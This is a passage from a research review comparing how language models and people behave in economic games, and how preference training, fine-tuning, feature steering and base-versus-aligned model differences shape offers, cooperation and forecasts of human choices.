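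Five of the ten models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1) offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as people do. The other five gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. DeepSeek-R1 distinguished between the games as a self-interested strategist would. It almost always gave nothing as a dictator, and in the ultimatum game it reasoned in writing about how little it could offer without being refused. Nine of the ten models also offered less, though sometimes only slightly, when told that they already owned 493 rupees, while prior wealth had no significant effect on people.

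All of these prompts began by telling the model to respond "as if you are human". In a second version of the ultimatum prompt, Polachek and colleagues repeated this request just before the answer, and seven of the ten models offered more. One of them was GPT-4o, which had already offered 34%, so the reminder made its offer less like those of the people it was supposed to imitate. These models seem to associate the word "human" with generosity, regardless of what people did in the experiment. Because every prompt contained the request at least once, the results don't show how the models would have played without it.

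### Successive versions of one family

The table follows four lines of models from older to newer versions. The cooperation rates come from Affonso, who pooled ten cooperation games, and the ultimatum offers from Polachek and colleagues.

| Behaviour | People | Models, from older to newer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, OpenAI's Mini models | about 37% | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
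| Cooperation, Google's Flash models | about 37% | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Ultimatum offers, OpenAI | 19% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 28%, GPT-4 23%, GPT-4o 34%, GPT-5.1 45% |
| Ultimatum offers, Google's Pro models | 19% | Gemini 1.5 2%, Gemini 2.5 38% |

None of these model lines moves steadily towards human behaviour. In both cooperation series, the middle version is closest to the human figure, and the newest has moved well past it, falling below it at OpenAI and rising above it at Google. GPT-5.1's offers are further from the human average than those of any earlier OpenAI model in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro is about as far above the human level as Gemini 1.5 Pro was below it. By contrast, the four Anthropic frontier models that Affonso tested hardly changed, all cooperating between 69% and 71.5% of the time.

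Models' expectations about other players don't become steadily more human either. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied what 20 models expect of receivers in the trust game. They showed a model five invented exchanges and asked it to predict what share of the money another receiver would return. They used the prediction to generate five new exchanges, showed the model those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Five exchanges are too few to outweigh a model's prior expectations, so its predictions drift towards them wherever the process starts.

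Yan and colleagues compared these expectations with Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, in which people returned 37.2% on average. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest, while those of the later GPT-5.2 were lower than what people return. However, the meta-analysis collects the averages of many experiments, which presumably vary less than individuals do, so GPT-4.1 may still underestimate how much people differ from one another.

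Yan and colleagues' main task measured prediction, but they also had GPT-4.1 play as the receiver. Its expectations predicted its own returns fairly well (a correlation of 0.82), though the human data predicted them almost as well.

The most direct test of whether newer models behave more like people uses a gambling task rather than a game against another player. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, call this idea the "human-like evolution" hypothesis and suggest that RLHF may contribute to it. They ran 30 sessions each with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and compared the results with data from 747 people. In each of 90 trials, the player chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

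The hypothesis held on one measure, how often the models gambled. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people, while the rates of the three older models differed significantly from the human rate. But an agent that maximizes its average winnings would gamble 55% of the time, which is also close to GPT-4.1's rate, so the match with people doesn't show that GPT-4.1 chose for human reasons.

Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how each player values gambles. In trials where the player could refuse and get nothing, an equal chance of winning G or losing L is worth

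0.5G^α − 0.5λL^α.

Here α describes how value grows with the amount, and λ is loss aversion. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. λ fell from 2.72 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were in between, with values comparable to people's. By this formula, a player with GPT-3.5's loss aversion turns down an even chance to win 40 points or lose 20, although this gains 10 points on average. A player with GPT-4.1's accepts an even chance to win 40 or lose 54, although this loses 7 points on average.

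The newer models also chose more consistently. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made choices about as noisy as people's, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were significantly less noisy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the results partly support their hypothesis. GPT-4.1 matched people in how often it gambled but moved away from them in how it weighed losses and how much its choices varied.

They suggest that alignment training may also explain the fall in loss aversion, because raters probably find mathematically sound advice more helpful. This might explain why λ fell towards 1, the value at which gains and losses count equally, but not why it fell well below 1. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes an older study by Chen and colleagues, which likewise found that successive GPT models became more rational by textbook standards. GPT-4.1's λ, however, is neither typical of people nor the value that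 maximizes winnings.

### Developer, size and training

These surveys show that behaviour changed between versions but not why, because successive versions can differ in training text, size, reasoning training and preference training at once. Size can matter a great deal. In Affonso's games, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 38.5% of the time, but the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano only 15.1%. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without the extra reasoning and 26.5% with it. But this compares two ways of running the same model, so it doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training.

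Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation and trust better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Affonso attributes the models' shared competitive skill to learning from similar text, and their differences in cooperation to each developer's alignment procedure. This is a reasonable guess, but developers also choose different pretraining data, and Affonso acknowledges that such a survey cannot identify the mechanism.

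Even if Affonso is right about alignment, it doesn't follow that RLHF makes models more human. OpenAI and Google presumably used preference training for every version in the table, yet cooperation fell in one family and rose in the other. The most cooperative models came from Anthropic, which also uses constitutional AI, in which a model replaces some of the human ratings by judging answers against written principles. Preference training could strongly affect cooperation but push each developer's models towards a different level.

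Yan and colleagues also provide a rough check on whether models that people prefer have more humanlike expectations. They used scores from LMArena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, much as raters do in RLHF. These scores did not correlate significantly with how closely a model's expectations matched the human data. Models that gave riskier answers on a safety benchmark did match people somewhat better. Judging by the reported statistics, that correlation rests on only about 13 models, and a moderate effect of human approval could easily go undetected with so few.

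## What preference training should do, and experiments that alter the training

Researchers can study preference training more directly than by comparing released models. They can work out mathematically which answers the training objective favours, or change how a single model works and measure how its choices change. The theory gives some support to Gu's compression claim about the spread of answers, but it does not settle where the answers are centred. The experiments show that training can change play a great deal, although none of those below used RLHF.

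### The objective and its solution

RLHF weighs reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the version that came out of SFT. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, training therefore searches for the distribution of answers π that maximizes

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

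The solution is a standard result in reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative for each answer's probability to zero while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Here x is a possible answer, such as an offer of 40%. π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gives this answer, r(x) is the answer's reward, and π*(x) is its probability after ideal training. β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probabilities. Training thus shifts the starting distribution towards well-rewarded answers by multiplying each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. DPO is derived from the same formula, so in theory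 it and RLHF lead to the same result.

As a hypothetical example of how the tilt changes offers in the ultimatum game, suppose the starting model makes one of four offers, the reward rises with the offer, and β is 1.

| Offer (share of the pie) | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability × exp(reward) | 0.10 | 0.54 | 2.22 | 8.03 |
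| Probability after training | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The standard deviation of the offers falls from about 16 to 8.5 percentage points, as the compression claim predicts. The average offer rises from 36% to 46%, but this is no closer to the human average of about 40%, since it moves from about 4 points below that average to about 6 points above it.

The average offer after training depends on which offers the reward favours. Suppose the starting model also offers 70% of the pie one time in twenty (and 50% that much less often), and raters find the 70% offer so kind that it earns a reward of 5. After training, the model makes that offer about 43% of the time, and its average offer rises from 37% to 56%. A reward that peaks above the equal split would therefore produce over-giving like that of Araujo and Uhlig's smallest models. The spread of offers would still shrink, in this case from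 about 18 to 14 percentage points.

Preference training can also increase the spread of a model's offers. A model that offers half the money 90% of the time and nothing 10% of the time has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the reward for offering nothing were 2.2 higher than the reward for offering half, training with β = 1 would make the two offers about equally likely and raise the standard deviation to 25 points. Preference training narrows behaviour when it rewards what the model already does most often. This is probably the usual case, since SFT has already taught the model the kind of answer that raters like, but the method itself doesn't guarantee it.

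### Preference collapse

The strength of the tilt depends on β. In the table's example, a stronger penalty (β = 3) would leave the average offer at 41% and the standard deviation at about 14 points. With a weak penalty (β = 0.25), the model would offer half 99% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty makes RLHF misrepresent the raters' preferences. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the trained model practically ignores what a minority of raters prefer.

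To see how this can happen, consider how a reward model turns choices into scores. In the usual method, it sets the rewards of answers A and B so that

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

equals the share of raters who prefer A. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that offers half, and 40% prefer one that offers a third. By the tilt formula, the odds of offering half after training are the odds before training times (60/40)^(1/β). If the starting model makes both offers equally often and β is 1, the trained model offers half 60% of the time, exactly in line with the raters. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the odds become about 58 to 1. The model then offers half 98% of the time, and the view of 40% of the raters survives in 2% of the answers.

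The result also depends on the starting model. If it favoured half by four to one, β = 1 would give odds of six to one, or 86%, even though only 60% of raters prefer that answer. The trained model reproduces the raters' mix only for certain combinations of β and starting model. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a different penalty, which makes the model's answers follow the proportions implied by the reward model. This would fix the collapse, but the model would then match the variety in what people approve of, which may be quite different from the variety in what they do.

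*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could give. This rules out total collapse at the optimum, but an answer's probability could still fall to 2%, or to one in a million. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses the same formula to show that the optimum approaches the single best-rewarded output as β, the weight of the penalty, approaches zero. It adds that during training the penalty acts only on outputs that the model still produces. A real training run may therefore end up narrower than the formula predicts, because once a kind of answer has practically disappeared, little in the training would bring it back.

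*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that mode collapse comes from the objective of maximizing average reward. When several outcomes are equally good, the average is the same whether a model produces all of them or only one. In practice, trained models often settle on a few. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a version of this for reasoning training. Once all of a model's answers are correct, every way of dividing the probability among them scores equally well, so which answers remain likely depends on accidents of training. The KL penalty should help here, since by the tilt formula equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions.

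In experiments with a very small model on tasks with checkable answers, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a stronger penalty preserved more variety but made the model less likely to find a correct solution in eight attempts. Developers who care mainly about good answers therefore have a reason to keep the penalty weak.

Narrowing could affect how a model predicts people as well as how it plays. In the first example, training cuts the probability of offering nothing from 10% to 1%. If the model's forecasts shift in the same way, it will underestimate how often people are selfish. That would fit the finding that aligned models predict people less accurately than base models do in repeated games.

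### What people approve of in a split

If the reward determines where the centre goes, it matters which divisions of money people approve of. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* has the most useful data on this. In its first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every way of dividing £10 in the dictator game on a four-step scale from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (+1). They could earn a bonus by choosing the rating that most others chose, so their answers reflect what they believe the shared norm to be, not only their private opinions. Half judged a human dictator, and the rest judged a language model to which a person had handed over the decision.

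These are the average ratings for some of the splits, calculated from the study's regression results:

| Amount given, out of £10 | £0 | £2 | £4 | £5 | £6 | £8 | £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | −0.75 | −0.42 | +0.18 | +0.78 | +0.52 | +0.24 | +0.13 |
| A language model decides for a person | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.03 | +0.58 | +0.40 | +0.18 | +0.20 |

Approval peaks at the equal split, whoever decides, and falls much more steeply on the selfish side than on the generous side. Participants in the norm study rated giving everything away as mildly appropriate and keeping everything as the least appropriate choice. Yet in Engel's meta-analysis, 36% of dictators kept everything, and the average gift was 28%, which the norm study's participants would have rated as slightly inappropriate.

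People can agree entirely about the norm and still behave this differently. The study presents a simple formula from the literature on norms, in which a person who falls short of the norm loses some satisfaction, and the loss grows with the square of the shortfall. Applied to a dictator who has £10, gives c and regards £5 as the norm, it becomes

u = 10 − c − γ(5 − c)²,

where γ measures how much the person cares about following the norm. The best gift is 5 − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that is negative. Someone with γ = 1 gives £4.50, someone with γ = 0.25 gives £3, and anyone with γ of 0.1 or less gives nothing, although all of them believe that £5 is right. For a rater with no money at stake, the first part of the formula drops out, and only the norm remains.

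On this reasoning, preference training should move a model's gifts in the dictator game towards half, and away from what people give. In the ultimatum game, where people offer about 40%, the same shift would leave the model's offers close to the human average. This may be one reason why ultimatum game results seem to suggest that RLHF makes models behave like people.

The norm study may not predict what RLHF rewards, because its participants rated only the splits, whereas RLHF raters compare written answers, mostly about other subjects, and may reward politeness or clear explanations more than the division itself. These norms alone also cannot explain why some models give away more than half, since approval peaks at exactly half. Approval falls only gradually above that point, so training would do little to discourage over-giving, but something else would have to cause it.

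In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it is to reject each offer in the ultimatum game. They generally considered it inappropriate to reject more than half of the money, but less so when the offer came from a language model acting for a person. The study's interpretation is that people don't want a machine to be too generous with its client's money. For low offers, there was no clear difference between judgments of offers from people and from models.

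### Fine-tuning GPT-4o to be "rational" or "moral"

The most informative experiment on training and play uses SFT. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in simplified games with two options per move. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. In the trust game, the sender either invests or doesn't, and the receiver either shares the proceeds or keeps them. In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers either an equal or an unequal split. Each game had six sets of payoffs, taken from an earlier experiment with 112 people, and GPT-4o played each set 50 times. Lu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which had been through reasoning training.

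They then made two new versions of GPT-4o, each with SFT on 400 worked examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. In every example, the answer calculated the best strategy step by step for a player who expects others to cooperate as often as people do. For the "rational" version, the best strategy was the one that earned the player the most. The "moral" version maximized

(1 − κ) · (own payoff, given what others are likely to do) + κ · (own payoff if others used the same strategy),

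with κ = 0.5. The second part follows Kant's idea of acting only in ways that one could want everyone to act.

The table gives average rates in per cent. The results for o4-mini were almost the same as for o3-mini.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | "Rational" GPT-4o | "Moral" GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate as first player | 30 | 97 | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 89 |
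| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust game: invest | 44 | 97 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: share the proceeds | 33 | 95 | 0 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51 | 96 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 49 |

Before any extra training, GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did and barely reacted to the payoffs. As first players in the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated between 18% and 43% of the time, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o cooperated at least 94% of the time whatever the payoffs were. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's readiness to put others first in some of their tests may come from general alignment training for helpfulness and harmlessness. This explanation fits the norm study, but they had no base model to compare GPT-4o with.

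GPT-4o's predictions about other players were less extreme than its own play. It cooperated 97% of the time as first player but predicted that others would do so only 53% of the time. People cooperated 30% of the time in that role and expected others to do so 33% of the time. The prompts didn't specify who the other player was, so GPT-4o's predictions may not have been about people.

Neither model matches people well. Averaged over the seven rates in the table, GPT-4o differs from people by about 43 percentage points and o3-mini by about 29. Most of these people were rather selfish, so o3-mini, which plays almost exactly like a selfish textbook player, is closer to them than GPT-4o, the friendly chat model.

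SFT clearly changed play. The "rational" version stopped cooperating as second player in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o had almost always cooperated if the first player did. The "moral" version still cooperated in most cases but became sensitive to the payoffs, as its formula requires. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it cooperated only 32% of the time after the other player had cooperated. Two players who both cooperate get 45 each. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would get 90 half the time and 10 half the time, or 50 on average, so the formula doesn't require cooperation here. In the other five sets of payoffs, mutual cooperation gives a higher average than this pattern, and the model almost always cooperated.

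The "rational" version often acted irrationally outside the choices that the examples taught best. It always cooperated as first player, although by its own stated expectations it would have earned more by defecting. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the examples, many of which they picked because cooperating first was the best move. In the trust game, it shared the proceeds more than half the time, which a selfish receiver never does. It also rejected every offer of 15 points out of 100, although rejecting left it with only 10. People accepted such offers 81% of the time, and o3-mini always did. The training appears to have taught the model a way of answering one kind of question more than a general preference for money.

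On the same average over seven rates, the "rational" version's gap from people narrowed slightly, from 43 points to 38, while the "moral" version's gap widened slightly, to 47. Lu and colleagues trained neither version to imitate people, so these changes were incidental. Their experiment also provides little direct evidence about RLHF, because GPT-4o had already been through it and the results show the effect of adding a small amount of SFT.

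The effects did extend to tasks that were very different from the training examples. In a pricing game between two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the price a monopolist would charge was 1.93. When the prompt encouraged competition, two "rational" sellers charged roughly the competitive price and two "moral" sellers often charged slightly less, while two copies of the original GPT-4o charged more than the competitive price. There are no human results for this task.

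In another test, Lu and colleagues asked the models about self-driving cars, using questions from a study with 182 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave an average of 60 for the view that a car carrying them and a family member should sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. Their willingness to buy such a car averaged about 27, compared with 46 for a car that always protects its passengers. GPT-4o gave 96 for saving more lives, 66 for buying that car and 14 for buying the protective one. Unlike people, it preferred to buy the car it approved of. Its ratings of what the car should do also varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 7 points instead of 29. We would expect these answers from a model that has learned what people approve of, but without a base model for comparison, other explanations remain possible.

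### Training on economics problems

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, tested whether training a model to solve economics problems also changes how it plays games. They started with a 7B model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They first trained it with SFT on 868 worked solutions by a larger model, filtered for correct final answers. They then gave it reasoning training on 1,800 questions about topics such as equilibria, repeated games and behavioural biases. The model produced a group of answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average under a fixed set of rules.

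Afterwards, the models played ten games against copies of themselves, 20 times each. Zhou and colleagues counted how often the two players reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player could gain by changing only their own. The models also played competitive games against fixed opponents. Zhou and colleagues report that the trained models played in a more economically rational way, even though they had never practised against another player.

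This supports the idea that training on checkable problems can carry over to how a model plays games and push its play towards the payoff-maximizing benchmark. But many of the training questions were about game theory, so the training was already close to the task. The results for o3-mini and o4-mini hint that training on less related subjects can also carry over, because OpenAI optimized those models for science, mathematics and programming, and they too played close to the benchmark. However, they differ from GPT-4o in more than their reasoning training. Zhou and colleagues also cite a finding by Piedrahita and colleagues that greater reasoning ability can undermine cooperation in public goods games.

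Neither experiment was designed to make models behave like people, and equilibrium play generally differs from human play. Yet a model that shifts from very cooperative to selfish passes through the human range. As first player, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, people 30% and o3-mini 1%. A model with preference training and a moderate amount of reasoning training might well cooperate about 30% of the time because the effects of the two happened to offset each other, even though neither had made it more like a person.

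### Internal features behind giving

A third kind of experiment changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without altering its training. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an aligned model from Meta. Under a neutral prompt, the model gave 46.4% in the dictator game, much closer to the equal split that people approve of than to the 28% they give.

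To find out what produces this generosity, Zhang and colleagues gave the model pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave 49.1% when the word was "generous" and 22.1% when it was "selfish". They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate "features", to find what differed inside the model. They selected the 2,048 features most closely and consistently linked to the contrast, a tiny fraction of the total. Many of these make the model more likely to produce recognizable words, such as "split" and "equal" or "zero" and "minimal".

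Next, they kept the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Doing this to 328 features that are relatively more active when the model solves multi-step reasoning problems lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the values of a similar number of features linked to quicker judgements lowered it by only 1.0 point, and doing so for a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. Features linked to strategy had a large effect, while those linked to sentiment had very little. In this model, generosity seems to have more to do with working out a division than with producing kind words, although the feature labels are rough.

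Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the features into a single "generous" direction and pushed the model's activity forward or backward along it under neutral prompts. A stronger forward push moved dictator gifts closer to half, while a backward push moved them closer to zero. The same direction also shifted offers and demands in the ultimatum game, contributions to public goods and investments in the trust game. It had almost no effect on three numerical puzzles that involved no other person, so it did not just make the model write larger numbers.

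Such a push made the model more like people in the trust game but less like them in the dictator game. It raised the average investment in the trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, much closer to the 51% that people send in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. In the dictator game, the model already gave far more than people do, and the push increased its giving further. Before any intervention, the model gave 46% to someone who could do nothing in return but invested only 16% with someone who could share the profit. People send a larger share in the trust game than in the dictator game, so making the model more or less generous in both games cannot correct this difference.

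The experiment shows that a shared set of internal features affects giving in several games, so training that changed those features could change play in all those games, even if the training never involved a game. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the model and studied only the aligned version, so the features could come from pretraining text, SFT or preference training. If the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the same features, and they influenced its choices in the same way, that would be strong evidence that RLHF did not create them.

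## Base models compared with their aligned versions

A base model and its aligned version have the same size and pretraining text, so any difference in their behavior must come from post-training or from how researchers prompt them. This makes the comparison more informative than a survey of released models, which can differ in size, pretraining text and post-training all at once. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from the rest of post-training unless it includes an intermediate version, and it is limited to open models.

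Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts people's moves. A base model can continue the transcript of a game, and the probabilities it gives to the possible next moves are a forecast of what the person will do.

### Predicting people's moves in repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds. The pairs come from 23 model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, and the largest models have 72B parameters.

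There are four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with each round, and the human participant accepts or rejects the other player's proposals. In persuasion, a seller describes a product in each of 20 rounds and a human buyer decides whether to buy it. The seller profits from every sale, even of a bad product, so the buyer has to learn how far to trust the descriptions. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers for a single item, and the participant can accept, refuse or trade with someone else. The matrix games are the ten-round prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes that 195 people played in Akata and colleagues' study.

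For each decision, the model read the rules, the participant's role and the game so far. The prompt ended with an unfinished line of code, so that the next token had to be the decision. Shapira and colleagues didn't have the model write anything. They read off the probabilities of the permitted decisions and calculated, for bargaining,

forecast = P(accept) / (P(accept) + P(reject)).

They then correlated each model's forecasts with the actual decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. The version with the higher correlation won the comparison.

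They excluded a pair from a game if either version put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted decisions, or if neither version reached a correlation of 0.3. These filters removed just over half of the 480 possible comparisons. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235. The table gives base wins first and aligned wins second, with and without the filters.

| Game | Human decisions | With filters | All 120 pairs |
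|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75–4 | 100–20 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32–4 | 87–33 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25–1 | 94–26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81–13 | 99–21 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213–22 | 380–100 |

The filters make the base models' overall lead look larger, at almost ten to one instead of about four to one, though base models win in every game even without them. In persuasion, after the weak answers were excluded, the correlation threshold removed 13 wins for aligned models and only three for base models. Many aligned models had correlations just below 0.3, while their base versions were further below it. Ignoring a win with a correlation of 0.05 over one of 0.02 is reasonable, but the 0.3 threshold happened to favour the base models.

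Shapira and colleagues estimate that the probability of such a result arising by chance is less than one in 10^40. Their estimate assumes the comparisons are independent, but 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and a few models appear in two pairs. The direction of the result still holds, because base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

Win counts also don't show how much better the winning version did. The next table shows correlations for four of the pairs, with the base version before the arrow and the aligned version after it. The last column is for lotteries, which are choices between two gambles with no other player.

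| Model | Bargaining | Negotiation | Repeated matrix games | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → −0.03 | 0.35 → −0.02 | 0.41 → −0.15 | 0.19 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.38 → 0.04 | 0.47 → 0.40 | 0.46 → 0.69 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.44 → −0.14 | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.48 → 0.16 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.23 → −0.07 | 0.24 → −0.13 | 0.51 → 0.34 | 0.77 → 0.74 |

In bargaining and negotiation, the forecasts of these aligned models are almost unrelated to what people did. The matrix games contributed the most wins for base models but had the narrowest margins, usually much smaller than those in bargaining and negotiation. The median difference between base and aligned versions in the matrix games was 0.04 for models below 3B and 0.11 for models of 14B or more, compared with 0.22 and 0.36 in bargaining.

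### Whether the prompt explains the gap

In the main comparison, base models received the prompt as plain text and aligned models received it in their chat template. The template could have caused the difference, so Shapira and colleagues repeated the test with the same format for both versions. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, which the base models had not been trained on. About half of the original ratio seems to depend on the format, but base models keep a large advantage.

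An aligned model might also read the prompt as asking what it would do itself, and so play the game instead of predicting a person's choice. Shapira and colleagues tried other wordings in bargaining and negotiation, including one that asked the model to predict what a participant had decided. With that wording, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons. Describing the player as selfish, fair-minded, emotional or expert made little difference. Across all ten usable versions of the prompt, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

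Four other versions of the prompt were unusable. Three of them replaced the unfinished line of code with something looser, such as "The decision is:", and the base models then spread their probability over many words that weren't decisions. A base model therefore forecasts well only when the prompt makes it very likely that the next word will be a decision.

The human participants all played against language models, or against moves that a language model had produced, and no prompt can fix this limitation. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, the experimenters gave the opponent a name such as Alice and did not say that it was a machine. In the matrix games, they told participants that they might face a person or an artificial agent. People's reactions were probably genuine, but they were responding to a chat model's offers and messages. We don't know whether base models would be as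 far ahead of their aligned versions in predicting how people treat each other.

### One-shot games, lotteries and first rounds

The result reverses when there is no history. Shapira and colleagues tested the models on 2,416 one-shot games, each with two players and two options, with about 93,000 human decisions. In 57 of 71 pairs of base and aligned models, the aligned model better predicted the share of people who chose each option. Aligned models were also more accurate in 62 of 90 comparisons on 1,001 lottery choices.

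A similar reversal appears within the longer games. In the first round, aligned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round onwards, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games. The first-round figures are useful because the people and the rules are the same as in the later rounds. But of the three first-round leads, only the one in bargaining is larger than chance could easily produce.

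The one-shot result conflicts with the appendix, where Shapira and colleagues list every model's correlation with human choices in these games. All of the correlations lie between −0.13 and 0.16. If these are correct, no pair passed the threshold of 0.3, yet the result is based on 71 pairs. Either the list or the count of 57 to 14 must be wrong. The list is more likely to be wrong, since models that predict lotteries well should have some ability to predict simple games, but until someone corrects it, the one-shot result deserves less confidence than the rest.

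The lottery result is also less general than the total makes it look. Judging by the rounded correlations in the appendix, the base version did better in 19 comparisons among the Qwen pairs and the aligned version in seven, with three too close to call. In nearly all the other families, the aligned version did better, often because the base model was very poor. The base version of Yi 1.5 34B had a correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.74 for its aligned version. Most of the Qwen base models above 3B already had correlations of 0.6 or more, which left little for alignment to improve. This looks more like a difference in how well the models handle the question than a change in how they predict people will behave.

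### The normative-bias hypothesis

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by a normative bias. Raters approve of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so alignment training leads a model to expect the behaviour that people endorse. The model therefore predicts people well in simple situations, where they behave roughly as the norm requires, but poorly in long interactions, where they bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them. In terms of the tilt formula, training has lowered the probability of choices that many people make but would not recommend.

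Their main evidence comes from the one-shot games. For each game, they calculated how often players would choose each option in a Nash equilibrium. Human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with these probabilities. The average correlation was 0.41 for the forecasts of aligned models and 0.28 for those of base models. The aligned version was closer to equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs.

But RLHF, the proposed cause, rewards answers that raters approve of, which may differ from the rational play that an equilibrium describes. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, but a rater who values fairness would presumably prefer cooperation. Training on human approval should therefore push forecasts away from equilibrium in such games. If aligned models do move towards it, SFT on textbook-style answers or reasoning training is a more natural explanation than RLHF.

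The human correlation of 0.62 is also higher than that of either kind of model, so by this measure the aligned models do not overestimate how closely people follow the equilibrium. They may just understand the payoffs better than base models do, which would bring their forecasts closer to both the equilibrium and people's choices. Shapira and colleagues argue convincingly that alignment can't simply have damaged the models, because then they would do worse everywhere. But post-training could still help a model understand a short question while making it worse at using a long history. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that one-shot games are familiar from textbooks and the longer games are not, which would explain some of the pattern without any bias towards approved behaviour.

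The correlations also could not reveal the most obvious kind of normative bias. If an aligned model overestimated cooperation by 20 percentage points in every situation, its forecasts would rise and fall with people's behaviour exactly as before, so its correlation would not change. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would have to check whether aligned models' forecasts err towards fairness and cooperation, and by how much.

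Another possible explanation is that base models are good at continuing patterns. In persuasion and the matrix games, the transcript includes the participant's earlier decisions, which people often repeat. A base model could therefore predict better without understanding anything about trust or revenge. However, this can't explain the large gaps in bargaining and negotiation, because those games end as soon as the participant accepts. Every earlier decision in the transcript is therefore a refusal, and there is no varied pattern to copy.

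### Hundreds of experiments in one dataset

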